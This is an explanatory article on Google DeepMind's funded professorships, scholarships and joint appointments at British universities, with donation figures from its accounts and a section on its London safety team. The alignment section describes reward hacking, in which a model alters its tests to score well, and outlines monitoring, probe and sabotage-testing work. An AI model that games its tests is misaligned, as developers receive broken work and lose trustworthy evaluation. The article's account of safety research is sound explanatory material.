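# DeepMind-funded professorships, scholarships and joint appointments at British universities

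## DeepMind, its London safety teams and the British universities around them

Google DeepMind is an artificial intelligence (AI) company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It has its headquarters in London and had about 6,000 employees in 2025. For more than a decade it has funded professorships, scholarships and research posts at British universities, and some of its researchers have worked for a university at the same time. It also employs people in London to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, and such people might train at the universities it funds.

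### The company and its founders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010. Google confirmed on 26 January 2014 that it was buying the company, and press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis ran the merged company until August 2026. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026), he then became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Bonk's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) names Koray Kavukcuoglu as his successor in day-to-day leadership.

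DeepMind's links to British universities predate its gifts to them and began with two of its three founders, Hassabis and Legg. Hassabis was an undergraduate at Cambridge, and *The DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*, from Queens' College, Cambridge, lists him as a 1994 entrant and an honorary fellow. He took his doctorate at University College London (UCL) in 2009 with a thesis on how the brain handles memories of past events. Legg wrote his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, at the University of Lugano in Switzerland and then moved to UCL, where he met Hassabis at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Biographical listings have Hassabis working at UCL until 2012, so he was at both the university and the start-up for about two years.

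### Alignment, AI safety and the people who work on them

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, including when the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. Suppose a developer trains a program by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the program learns to alter the tests. It gets a high score and the developer gets broken code. Researchers call this reward hacking, and current models do it. Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's alignment and safety team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes long interviews, in June 2026 that he doesn't expect it to grow by default into something catastrophic. A system trained on tasks lasting a week would most likely learn to cheat for a high score within the week, he argued, and a plan to take over the world needs a much longer horizon. He still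 thinks the bad outcome plausible enough to justify a lot of work. (He was speaking for himself and not for Google.)

AI safety is the field of preventing harm from AI systems, and alignment is one part of it. Another part, also discussed in Shah's interview, is testing whether a model can help somebody develop chemical or biological weapons. This falls outside alignment because a model that gave such help would be doing what its user asked.

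The line between alignment and general safety is blurry. Google DeepMind (2025) uses "socioaffective misalignment" for models that follow their instructions correctly but behave in ways that go against human wellbeing. A strict reader would file that under general safety. Anyone counting alignment papers has to decide beforehand how to classify such cases, because the choice can change the total a good deal.

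DeepMind has had a team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work) since 2016, according to Shah (2025), in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*. The present group, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, grew out of two earlier teams called Alignment and Scalable Alignment. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes its work, much of which is on monitoring. Current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and the team studies when a human or a second model can catch bad behaviour by reading it. Its central argument is that the written reasoning may have little to do with the answer on an easy task, but must contain the relevant information when the task is too hard to do without writing the reasoning out. Other members work on interpretability,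 the study of what goes on inside a model. Among other things, they build probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals and flag misuse. Others work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can tell who is right, or on tests that give a model a realistic chance to sabotage something and record whether it does. The team also contributes to Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities and deciding on protections.

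The team has also changed its view of what work is useful. Shah and Farquhar write that it used to favour conceptual approaches that might one day scale to superhuman systems, and avoided the everyday priorities of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Part of the team now works closely with the Gemini developers, reasoning that today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will matter. This complicates comparisons over time, since a university project close to the team's interests a few years ago might be far from them now.

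Shah and Farquhar give no headcount for the team. Its most recent published figure appears to date from August 2024, when a member told a reader that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one draws the boundaries. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so it may well be larger today. The 30 to 50 range excludes people who work on the safety of present-day products, and it covers every site. Shah's 2025 hiring notice offered most roles in San Francisco, Mountain View, London "or maybe New York". The London headcount is therefore some unpublished part of the 30 to 50, plus any growth since.

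DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports on a larger AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people, which Google was moving out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbyists, in early September 2026. Some staff worried that the team would lose independence. Judging by its name and size, this is most likely a different team from Shah's, so adding the two headcounts together would give a misleading total.

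### Five kinds of tie

Money and people move between DeepMind and the universities in several ways. The most important facts for judging influence in each case are who pays, who chooses the person, and who decides what that person works on.

| Tie | What it is | Who pays | Who chooses the person | Who sets the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowed chair | A professorship that continues after its first holder leaves | The university, out of the yearly income from the company's capital gift | The university | The professor, within the field named in the title |
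| Scholarship or studentship | Fees and living costs for a master's degree (scholarship) or a PhD (studentship) | The company, through a university or charity | The university or charity | The student and supervisor, or the syllabus on a taught course |
| Fellowship | A research post for someone who has recently finished a PhD | The company, through the host | The host university or institute | The fellow |
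| Joint appointment | Paid employment by both, with working time split | Each employer, for its share | Both, since each has to agree | The company in its share of the time, the academic in the rest |
| Honorary appointment | An unpaid university title that lets a company researcher teach or supervise | The company, as the researcher's ordinary employer | The university, from among people the company has already hired | The company, apart from students' projects |

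Most of the rows depend on the distinction between a gift and a research contract. A donor gets no right to the results and no say in the direction of the work. Under a research contract, the company pays for specified research. Google DeepMind's *Making AI more accessible for the next generation* describes the fellowships in terms that fit a gift, saying that senior company researchers can mentor the fellows but that the company "does not direct their research".

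Taken literally, that leaves little room for influence, but a donor can also exert it through the choice of subject and the personal contact that comes with an award. DeepMind has established chairs at Cambridge, Oxford and UCL, all in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. A university that accepts such a gift can appoint whom it likes, but only in that field. The company also offered its scholars a mentor from its staff and places at leading AI conferences. A young student may learn from a mentor which problems are interesting and which employers are hiring. How much this matters is an empirical question that the formal terms of the awards can't settle.

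The body that selects recipients can also change. From 2017 the company gave scholarship money to universities, which passed it on to students. As of 2026, the Martingale Foundation, a British charity that funds postgraduate study, runs the UK master's awards. Any records of who received what are therefore spread across many institutions.

Joint and honorary appointments are harder to tell apart from outside than the table suggests. Google DeepMind writes that "many" of its team hold university professorships, or teach or supervise students at Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial and elsewhere. It gives no number, and "professorship" can mean either a salaried post with two employers, like those several Oxford researchers took up under a 2014 agreement, or a title that costs the university nothing. These posts can carry very different influence, since a salaried professor with a laboratory may have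 a dozen students and a vote on whom the department hires next, while a visiting professor may co-supervise a single PhD.

DeepMind staff also mentor outside researchers, a channel that none of the five covers and that requires neither a gift to a university nor a job title. Shah wrote in 2025 that around 10 members of his team did substantial mentoring of outsiders, and that over the previous year they had supervised about 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Some of this mentoring runs through MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced mentors. Shah and Farquhar put the total at over 70 pieces of outside work in two years.

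### Talent and attention

How many of DeepMind's London safety researchers came through its ties with British universities, and did those ties draw academics toward alignment research or away from it?

Shah called hiring "by far our biggest resource bottleneck" and guessed that, for modest increases, adding a given percentage of staff would do about ten times as much good as adding the same percentage of computing power. University funding would ease this shortage if it reliably produced safety researchers.

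Answering it requires finding out where each researcher studied, who paid, and who supervised them. A researcher who held a DeepMind scholarship and then joined the safety team is a fairly clear case, as is one whose doctoral supervisor was on the company's payroll at the time. Taking a degree at Cambridge while the university had a DeepMind professor shows very little, since Cambridge trains many computer scientists and the company would have recruited there anyway. Even the clear cases leave some doubt, because a student keen enough on AI to win the scholarship might have ended up in the same job without it.

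The teams' small size adds to the difficulty. Three people are 10% of a team of 30 and 6% of a team of 50, so one wrong entry in a list of careers visibly changes the result. The roster also changes. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reported the departures of Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who left the AGI safety effort around August and September 2026, and a list drawn up in October would omit both. A search can't rely on PhDs alone either, because Shah's notice didn't ask for one in engineering roles and accepted comparable skill instead for research scientists.

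Google DeepMind says its postgraduate funding has helped hundreds of students worldwide. Its safety team has only a few dozen people, so most of those students must have gone elsewhere, even if everyone on the team once held an award. But a count of Google DeepMind's London staff would not show what share of its scholars went into safety, because it would miss former scholars who work on alignment at a rival company or at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

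The attention question is harder because it depends on what the funded people would have worked on without the money. If a postdoctoral fellow publishes on interpretability during a DeepMind fellowship and her PhD was also on interpretability, the fellowship probably let her carry on. If her PhD was on image recognition, the case for influence is stronger, but many people moved into alignment in those years without DeepMind's help, as language models improved and the subject became fashionable. The best comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed the same fellowship, and the host universities are the most likely to have those lists. Without them, one can compare funded academics with unfunded colleagues in the same department over the same years, which at least controls for the general trend.

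DeepMind's funding could plausibly draw university researchers toward alignment research or away from it. It could draw them away because few people at the company work on safety. If 30 to 50 people out of about 6,000 work on AGI safety, that is under 1% of the company, and a mentor picked at random would almost certainly work on something else. (The two headcounts come from different years, and many of the 6,000 are not researchers, so the true share among possible mentors is higher.) Joint appointments can have a similar effect, since an academic who spends most of the week on the company's products has less time for any university research, including alignment.

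The safety team does far more outside supervision than its size would suggest. Shah also says that when a member wants to pursue something important that needs neither Google's models nor its scale, he is more likely to recommend doing it as an external collaboration or through MATS. This policy gives alignment problems to outsiders, some of whom may be at British universities, though he doesn't say how many. Shah heads the team and was writing in a notice meant to attract applicants, so his account needs checking against the papers' author lists.

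Publication records are also incomplete. Shah and Farquhar say that the team's recent debate experiments, which take up most of its effort on overseeing stronger systems, are unpublished, as is most of its work on protections against severe risks. An academic who joined the company and moved into that work would seem, from a publication list, to have stopped doing research.

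## How much money DeepMind has given to universities

The best public record of DeepMind's giving is a sentence that recurs in its yearly accounts. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the legal entity behind the London business, files these accounts at Companies House, the British company register. In the *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the directors reported "academic donations and sponsorships of £3.9 million", down from £14.4 million in 2023. The oldest figures are in the 2017 accounts, where DeepMind (2018) reported "charitable and academic donations" of £8,153,193, up from £307,578 in 2016.

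### The yearly figures

| Year | Donations and sponsorships (£ million) | Change on the year before (£ million) | Running total from 2017 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.3 | | |
| 2017 | 8.2 | +7.8 | 8.2 |
| 2018 | 13.5 | +5.3 | 21.7 |
| 2019 | 6.3 | −7.2 | 28.0 |
| 2020 | 5.2 | −1.1 | 33.2 |
| 2021 | 5.5 | +0.3 | 38.7 |
| 2022 | 9.9 | +4.4 | 48.6 |
| 2023 | 14.4 | +4.5 | 63.0 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | −10.5 | 66.9 |

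Each set of accounts repeats the previous year's figure, and the figures for 2017, 2018, 2021, 2022 and 2023 all match across two filings. The label changed to "academic donations and sponsorships" after the first year, but DeepMind (2019) still gives the 2017 sum as £8.2 million, so the new label doesn't seem to have changed what was counted. The 2020 figure comes only from the following year's accounts, where DeepMind gave it for comparison.

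DeepMind donated about £67 million from 2017 to 2024, an average of £8.4 million a year, unadjusted for inflation. Few years were close to that average, and 2018 and 2023 together accounted for more than 40% of the total.

The series ends in 2024, at its lowest point since 2016, because no copy of the 2025 accounts had surfaced by early October 2026. They were due on 30 September, and DeepMind Technologies tends to file close to the deadline. A director signed the 2022 accounts on 28 September 2023, for example, and Companies House stamped them the next day. CompTrack's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, a listing of the company's filings, had the 2024 accounts as the newest in April 2026. It's too early to know whether 2024 was an odd year or the start of a lower level.

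In each of the five years below, DeepMind's donations to universities equalled about 1% or less of its administration expenses (the cost of running the business, mostly staff and services). DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2021) puts these expenses at £717 million for 2019, and donations equalled 0.88% of that. The figures in DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) give 0.44% for 2021 and 0.98% for 2022. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) puts expenses at £1,391 million for 2023, and donations equalled 1.04% of that. In 2024 donations equalled 0.35% of expenses of £1,114 million.

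The directors gave no reason for the fall in donations in 2024, which was much steeper than the fall in administration expenses. They attributed the fall in expenses to smaller recharges, the bills that other Alphabet companies send to DeepMind Technologies for staff and services. A shortage of money is unlikely, since profit rose from £113 million to £174 million. The 2023 total may have included a large one-off gift, or the company may have cut its programmes. Another Google company may also have taken over some of the giving after the merger with Google Brain in 2023, though the directors' statement that the merger "had no impact on the operations of the company" counts slightly against this.

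The auditor, Ernst & Young, checks the donations figure less thoroughly than the financial statements because the figure appears in the directors' report. The auditor's opinion covers only the statements. For the report, it confirms that the information is consistent with the statements and that the directors prepared it as the law requires. In a company with costs of over £1 billion, an error of a few hundred thousand pounds could easily go unnoticed.

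### What the figure covers and what it misses

The £67 million is a worldwide figure, and the accounts do not break it down by country, so the British share is unknown. The directors state that the company had no branches outside the United Kingdom, but it could still give to foreign universities, and Google DeepMind says its postgraduate funding has helped students around the world.

The figure also mixes gifts with sponsorship, and the directors don't define either word. A gift might pay for a PhD student, while sponsorship might pay for a conference that prints the company's logo on its programme, which does much less to shape research. AIwire (2020), a trade publication, blurred this distinction by describing the 2019 sum as "donations to university researchers" worth about $8.5 million, down from $18.2 million. The dollar amounts fit the £6.3 million and £13.5 million that DeepMind reported,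 but the company didn't name any recipients or mention researchers in its filing.

Salaries are a larger gap. According to the accounts, other Alphabet companies directly employ the whole workforce, so when a professor works part of the week for DeepMind, the company's share of the salary appears in these accounts, if at all, as a recharge within administration expenses. A handful of well-paid joint appointments could cost as much each year as the company gives to a university in scholarships, without appearing in the donations line.

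DeepMind's eight-year total also leaves out gifts from other Google companies. Google's £17 million for Oxford, for example, equals a quarter of that total. Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, reported a partnership with the university that made Google the first funding partner of a centre for human-inspired AI. Financially, there isn't much difference between the two donors. DeepMind Technologies earns its turnover by doing research and development for other companies in the group, so Google's money pays for DeepMind's gifts as well. The series also starts too late to include the seven-figure contribution to Oxford in 2014.

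Some of the money can be traced through Cambridge, which publishes its research income by sponsor. *Research grants and contracts*, in the university's official journal, the Cambridge University Reporter, lists three DeepMind grants totalling £500,000 in the year to July 2019, which was 2% of what Cambridge received for research from British industry. It lists one grant of £100,000 in 2021–22 and two totalling £235,000 in 2022–23. DeepMind isn't named among the British industrial sponsors of £50,000 or more in 2020–21 or 2023–24, though the combined entry for smaller sponsors could include it.

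These lists cover research grants and contracts, so they wouldn't normally include a capital gift for a chair. It's also unclear how much of this money DeepMind booked as donations and sponsorships, since some of it may have come under research contracts. The two sets of numbers therefore can't be subtracted from each other. The total also depends on which company is counted. In 2022–23 Cambridge listed Google separately, among overseas firms, with four grants worth £451,000, so a search for DeepMind alone would have found only about a third of the group's research funding there that year.

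According to the same lists, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body that funds much of Britain's computer science, paid Cambridge £41.2 million in 2022–23. DeepMind's worldwide donations in 2023 were about a third of that. Because public funders spent more, if DeepMind's money changed what academics work on, it would have had to do so by going to a few machine learning groups and a few people early in their careers.

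### How a capital gift becomes a salary

Since an endowed professor's pay comes out of the yearly income from the invested gift, the sum a university needs is the yearly cost of the post divided by the share of the fund that it pays out each year:

capital needed = yearly cost ÷ payout rate

For example, if a post costs £150,000 a year and the fund pays out 4%, the university needs £150,000 ÷ 0.04, or £3.75 million. A cautious university that pays out 3% needs £5 million for the same post, and one that pays out 5% needs £3 million.

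The payout has to stay below the investment return for the fund to last. Suppose the £3.75 million earns 6% in its first year and grows to £3.975 million. The university takes out £150,000 for the professor, leaving £3.825 million, 2% more than at the start. The next payout is £153,000. If prices and salaries also rise by 2% a year, the fund can pay for the post indefinitely. If the cost of the post rises by 3% a year, then after ten years it is about £202,000, while the fund pays about £183,000. The university then has to find the other £19,000 or leave the chair empty for a while.

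The £150,000 is more than the professor takes home. Under its regulations for another endowed chair, in Irish history, the University of Cambridge uses the fund's income to pay the stipend, national insurance, pension contributions and associated indirect costs. If an endowment covers only the salary, the department has to pay the other costs.

According to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Notices by the General Board* (2025), a gift of £4.2 million will fully fund the salary costs of the university's Kidani Professorship of Integrated Cancer Medicine. A 4% payout would yield £168,000 a year, and a payout of just under 3.6% would support a £150,000 post, so the illustration above is roughly right. Clinical professors may cost more than computer scientists, and prices have risen since 2018, so £4.2 million is probably on the high side for a machine learning chair at that time.

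Cambridge also plans to use an endowment to fund an EDSAC Professorship of Computer Science from October 2026, in the department that hosts the DeepMind chair. The Cambridge University Reporter's *Notices by the General Board* (2026) states that income from the fund will pay all of the post's salary costs. *The Hassabis Fellowship in Computer Science* (Queens' College, Cambridge) describes a smaller post, a teaching fellowship endowed in 2015 with a fund large enough for its yearly yield to cover the cost of a senior university teacher. If Hassabis gave that money himself, as the name suggests, it wouldn't appear in DeepMind's accounts.

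Endowing a PhD student costs less than endowing a professorship. The Cambridge University Reporter records a gift of £477,000 for studentships in mathematics, to which gift aid (tax that a charity reclaims on individuals' donations) added £119,250 and the university £198,750. At 4%, the initial fund of £795,000 would produce £31,800 a year, perhaps enough for one student at a time. The money needed to endow the Kidani chair could support about five students indefinitely.

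A university must keep the capital of a permanent endowment but can spend the capital of an expendable one. The University of Oxford's *The Dieter Schwarz Associate Professorship in Artificial Intelligence, Government and Policy Fund* (2022) sets up an expendable endowment for two AI posts. Even with no investment return, £3.75 million would pay for a post costing £150,000 a year for 25 years. Posts can also be temporary. Cambridge proposed the Kidani and EDSAC chairs "for a single tenure", which appears to commit the university to one holder of each chair and leave the next appointment to a later decision, although the fund remains.

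Yearly donations are therefore a poor guide to how much support universities have in a given year. If DeepMind paid £3.75 million for a chair in 2018, the whole sum would count towards 2018 and none of it towards the £3.9 million for 2024, even though it would still be supporting a professor. DeepMind Technologies cut its donations by 73% in 2024, but such a cut need not reduce the funding of any endowed professor. Scholarships are more vulnerable to cuts, because the company has to pay for each new intake.

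### Did the chairs cause the jump in 2018?

Donations rose by £5.3 million in 2018. The University of Cambridge announced a DeepMind chair that July, and UCL announced one on 20 September. Research Professional News reported that DeepMind would also support two postdoctoral researchers and a PhD student at UCL. At the Kidani price, the two chairs would have cost £8.4 million, about 60% of the year's total and more than the whole increase, so they could explain the rise.

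The filing does not make this link, though, and the dates fit only loosely. The University of Cambridge's job particulars, *The DeepMind Professorship of Machine Learning*, date the chair from 1 January 2019, the day after the company's 2018 financial year ended. Both universities hoped to have a professor in place by the autumn of 2019. If DeepMind paid when the Cambridge post was created, the money would count towards 2019, when its donations fell by more than half. Donors can also pay in stages. The last part of the Kidani gift, for example, is due in May 2027, two years after the university announced the gift.

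The Oxford chair suggests that DeepMind's yearly donations don't simply track its announcements. Exeter College, Oxford announced the post on 8 January 2021 in *DeepMind to fund Professorship of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but donations rose only from £5.2 million in 2020 to £5.5 million in 2021. A single payment of £4.2 million in either year would have left about £1 million for everything else DeepMind supported worldwide. It seems more likely that the company paid in instalments or that the chair cost less.

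If each of the three chairs cost £4.2 million, they would account for £12.6 million, about a fifth of the £67 million. That is a rough upper estimate for the professors' salaries, since the UCL gift also funded junior posts. The accounts don't show how the remaining £54 million or so was divided among students, fellows, events and institutions in Britain and abroad.

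## The endowed chairs at Cambridge, UCL and Oxford

Cambridge and Oxford both publish the rules for their professorships, so readers can check how much say DeepMind got over two of its three chairs. The main public source for the UCL chair is a short news item.

| | Cambridge | UCL | Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field in the title | Machine learning | Machine learning and AI | AI |
| Announced | July 2018 | September 2018 | January 2021 |
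| Holder | Neil Lawrence, from 2019 | Marc Deisenroth | Michael Bronstein, from January 2022 |
| DeepMind's payment | £3.5 million | No figure found | No figure found |
| Donor's seat on the selection board | None | Unknown | None |

### Cambridge

Only the Cambridge chair has a published funding figure. The university left the sum out of its July 2018 announcement, but a month earlier its General Board, which runs academic policy, had disclosed in the Cambridge University Reporter's *Report of the General Board* (2018) that DeepMind would give £3.5 million to support the full costs of the post. That comes to £140,000 a year at a 4% payout. Synced's *Amazon ML Director Begins DeepMind Professorship at Cambridge*, citing NS Tech, puts the whole gift to Cambridge at nearly £4 million, including £290,000 for students, and dates it to 2018, when DeepMind's donations jumped.

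The capital forms the DeepMind Fund for Machine Learning, which has three managers, none of them appointed by DeepMind: the head of the School of Technology (a group of departments that includes computer science), the head of the computer science department, and a member appointed by the computer science faculty board. The income goes towards the cost of the post, and the managers have discretion only over the surplus, including anything that builds up while the chair is empty. They can carry the surplus forward or, with the faculty board's approval, spend it on the professor's work or on graduate students in machine learning. A year without a professor would free enough money to fund one PhD student for a whole degree. An alignment student could qualify, but the managers would not have to choose one.

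Two other chairs in the same General Board report came with weaker commitments. The Health Foundation, a charity, agreed to pay for a professorship in healthcare improvement for ten years. The university created it for one named academic and would take the charity's name off the title if the money stopped. RAND Europe, a research institute, shared the cost of another chair, which would also lose its funder's name if the funding lapsed. A funder in that position keeps some leverage, because it can decline to go on paying. DeepMind gave up that leverage by handing over capital. Its chair has no time limit, and the company can't cut off the salary of a professor whose work it dislikes. (The published rules don't include the gift agreement itself, which could contain conditions on matters such as publicity.)

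DeepMind had no formal part in choosing the professor either. Cambridge appointed nine electors in early 2019, chaired by Andy Neely as the vice-chancellor's deputy. The university's Council nominated two of the others, and the General Board and the computer science faculty board nominated three each. Six of the nine were Cambridge academics. The other three were Andreas Krause of ETH Zürich, Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford and Michael Bronstein, then at Imperial College London, who later took DeepMind's Oxford chair.

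The University of Cambridge did, however, ask candidates for an outstanding record in "modern machine learning, including neural techniques", a history of winning grants and a commitment to training new researchers. Neural techniques learn by adjusting large networks of simple connected units. The wording suited DeepMind, which had built its reputation on these techniques, but by 2019 it also described much of the field. In the 2018 announcement Hassabis hoped the chair would help towards "safe and ethical AI", but none of the selection criteria mentioned safety, and no rule required the chair's holder to work towards that aim.

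The University of Cambridge promised the holder of its DeepMind-funded chair "full academic freedom to pursue research in the field of machine learning". On those terms, an alignment researcher who trains and studies models could have won the post, but someone who works on AI risk through philosophy almost certainly couldn't have.

There is more room for influence after the appointment. Cambridge lets its professors consult privately for outside organisations as long as the work doesn't interfere with their duties, and the university takes no part. Lecturing averages a little under 30 hours a year across the department, on top of supervision, examining and administration. A DeepMind Professor could therefore advise DeepMind for a fee with little of it becoming public, though no public evidence suggests that Lawrence does so. The chairholder can also take up a five-year fellowship at Queens',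 Hassabis's old college, which includes seven meals a week and a shared office, with no obligation to teach. Queens' lists Lawrence among its fellows.

Lawrence came to the chair after three years as director of machine learning at Amazon in Cambridge. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge appoints first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*, he was interested in probabilistic models, which attach probabilities to their answers, with uses in computational biology, personalised health and developing economies. He had also spent five years working with Data Science Africa, which connects machine learning researchers on the continent. He said people in Britain or Europe rarely ask a researcher to look at a problem "from end to end", but in Africa he could.

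His later research grew out of that experience. OpenUK's *Prof Neil Lawrence* gives his main interest as the interaction of machine learning with the physical world, and places his newer work where machine learning meets systems research, the study of how the parts of large computer systems fit together. A model in everyday use is one part of such a system. If a clinic uses one to predict how much medicine to order, and somebody changes how the clinic records its stock, the model's predictions can become wrong even though the model hasn't changed, and weeks may pass before anyone notices. DeepMind's gift pays for Lawrence's post, but a Senior AI Fellowship has funded this work. Queens' lists him as a Senior AI Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

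Lawrence also leads ai@cam, the university's flagship programme on AI. His website links to the Accelerate Science Programme, which applies machine learning to other sciences; the Data Trusts Initiative, which explores new ways of governing data; and the Digital Markets Unit, the part of Britain's competition regulator that oversees the largest technology firms, including Google. The last link is weak evidence of his independence, but a professor anxious to please his donor probably wouldn't include it.

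### UCL

UCL promised that its professor would have "full academic freedom to set their own research agenda", according to Research Professional News. The promise covered only the professor. DeepMind's two postdoctoral researchers and one PhD student may have had less freedom, since junior researchers often work on projects chosen by the head of their group.

No record of the sum, the selection panel or the length of the junior posts has come to light, so it is unclear whether DeepMind gave UCL capital or pays the salary for a fixed term. If it gave capital, the chair will outlast Deisenroth. If it pays a fixed-term salary, the post is closer to a sponsorship, and the company keeps the leverage that it gave up at Cambridge. The PhD studentship that DeepMind promised alongside the chair is also hard to trace. *8+ PhD spots in UCL Foundational AI program* (Brostow, 2019) advertised PhD places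 in UCL's computer science department with funding from DeepMind, Adobe, Niantic and others. DeepMind's share could be the promised studentship or an extra one.

Deisenroth was still at Imperial in June 2019, three months before UCL hoped to have its professor in place. That month he spoke at UCL, in the DeepMind/ELLIS CSML Seminar Series (2019), about data-efficient learning, which has remained his main subject. He argued that areas such as personalised healthcare and autonomous robots either have little data or consist of a few separate big-data problems, so programs have to learn from fairly small datasets.

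Bayesian optimisation, one of the methods in the talk, is one way a program can do this. Suppose each run of a nuclear fusion experiment is expensive and a researcher wants to find the best settings for the machine. The program fits a probabilistic model to the runs so far and uses it to predict the result of each untried setting, with a margin of uncertainty. It chooses the next setting by balancing a good prediction against high uncertainty, since an uncertain setting might turn out better than expected. After the run, it updates the model and chooses again. It usually needs far fewer runs than a random search. Vignesh Gopakumar, a PhD student in Deisenroth's group, works on both fusion and Bayesian optimisation, according to University College London's *Sustainability and Machine Learning Group*.

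The group also works on weather and climate. The University College London professor's website includes a paper on Graph-EFM, a weather model. Most machine learning weather models produce a single forecast, but Graph-EFM has a random element, so each run gives a slightly different one. A forecaster can run it as many times as needed and judge the uncertainty from how much the forecasts differ. The model represents the weather on a hierarchy of linked grids, which keeps each forecast consistent from one place to the next. Its errors were equal to or lower than those of comparable models that produce a single forecast.

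### Oxford

Oxford's regulation for its chair, the University of Oxford's *DeepMind Professor of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), dates from 22 November 2019 and has three clauses.

Clause 1 requires the professor to do research in AI, to lecture and give instruction in it, and to "generally promote its study in the University". It lists no duty to DeepMind.

Clause 2 sets up a board of nine electors to choose the professor:

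| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 1 | The vice-chancellor |
| 1 | The head of the college attached to the chair |
| 1 | An appointee of that college's governing body |
| 2 | Appointees of the university's Council |
| 1 | An appointee of the Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Board |
| 3 | Appointees of the Department of Computer Science |

If the head of the college is also vice-chancellor, Council appoints someone else to the vice-chancellor's seat. If the head can't or won't act, the college's governing body sends a substitute. The department and the college, where the professor will work, together hold five of the nine seats, a majority. DeepMind has no seat and no right to nominate or veto anyone, though the clause doesn't stop Council or the department from appointing an elector who works for the company. The clause assigns seats without naming people, so it doesn't show who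 chose Bronstein.

Clause 3 places the professor under Oxford's general regulations on the duties of professors and any more specific provisions that apply to the chair. Cambridge recorded the size of its fund, who manages it and how the income may be used, while Oxford's three clauses don't mention money or establish that a fund exists. They do provide for filling vacancies, which suggests that the university expected the chair to last, but Oxford may well use the same wording for posts with less secure funding.

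The University of Oxford's *DeepMind funds new post at Oxford University* gives no sum either. The post comes with a new research group and "the opportunity to pursue their own research interests". This is a little weaker than the "full academic freedom" offered at Cambridge and UCL, though the difference may be only in the wording. Hassabis said he looked forward to seeing whom the university appointed and where they decided to focus their research, which suggests that he didn't have a candidate in mind.

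Bronstein started on 1 January 2022, more than two years after the regulation. He works on geometric machine learning, which builds facts about shape and symmetry into a model. For example, what a protein does depends heavily on its shape, which stays the same when the protein is rotated. An ordinary neural network has to learn from many examples that a rotated copy is the same protein, while a geometric model has that rule built in. A similar idea works for social networks, where the order in which users are listed makes no difference. The University of Oxford's *Professor Michael Bronstein appointed as DeepMind Professor of Artificial Intelligence* lists uses of the field ranging from recommender systems to drug design.

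Deisenroth and Bronstein both left Imperial for these chairs. DeepMind's money strengthened UCL and Oxford, but those two appointments didn't increase the number of professors at British universities unless Imperial filled the vacated posts. Only the Cambridge chair brought someone back to a full-time academic career from a company, in this case Amazon.

### How much of the research is alignment?

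Research counts here if its stated aim is alignment, which includes detecting when a system is pursuing the wrong goal. Work that makes a model more accurate or lets it learn from less data doesn't count. A weather model can get tomorrow's rain wrong without pursuing the wrong goal.

By this test, alignment is not a main line of research for any of the holders. Deisenroth describes his research in the most detail. His website, *Marc Deisenroth* (University College London), lists 24 topics, from legged locomotion to Kalman filtering (a way of tracking something through noisy measurements), none of which meets the test. A few come close, such as imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying demonstrations. Alignment researchers also use this method, but Deisenroth lists it under robotics and control.

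His group is harder to classify because it names "responsible AI and AI safety" as one of its three areas of expertise. Its member list gives topics for 27 of its 28 current and former researchers, but none of the topics is alignment or AI safety. Two researchers have related topics. Maria Perez-Ortiz, the group's other principal investigator, works on responsible AI. Jackie Kay, who finished a PhD there in 2024, worked on sociotechnical AI, which deals with AI systems together with the society that uses them. Noah Siegel, a current PhD student, has no topics listed and could be an exception.

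Lawrence's work on deployed systems comes closer to passing the test than anything Deisenroth or Bronstein lists. When the clinic's predictions go wrong, the system no longer does what its owner wanted, so research that catches the problem would pass on a generous reading. It fails on a strict reading because the fault lies in the information the model receives and the model has no hidden aim. Bronstein's research on proteins and networks fails on either reading.

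These results are based on how the three professors and their institutions describe the research, not on a check of every publication since 2019. Such a check might find a few alignment papers, but it is unlikely to change the main result, because a professor who had made alignment a priority would probably mention it on his website.

The donor may have had nothing to do with this outcome. Few senior academics worked on alignment in 2019, and a board looking for the strongest record in machine learning would probably have chosen someone from outside the subject anyway. All three men also arrived with established interests. Deisenroth, the University College London professor, for instance, still lists the themes of his 2019 talk on his website. His topics have shifted slightly. The site had no separate heading for environment and sustainability in December 2024 but did by 2026. However, he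 was already directing work on that subject at the Alan Turing Institute in December 2024, so that work is a more obvious explanation than DeepMind.

### Second posts

Deisenroth now works for the company that funded his chair. In April 2026 his website described him as a Research Director at Google DeepMind as well as a UCL professor. The site didn't list the DeepMind job in December 2024 but did by January 2026. These dates come from unofficial copies of the site. ELLIIT's *Marc Deisenroth*, a conference biography from a Swedish research network, doesn't mention the job, but the same text was online by June 2025, so the omission isn't evidence that he has left. If the biography was up to date then, he probably started in the second half of 2025.

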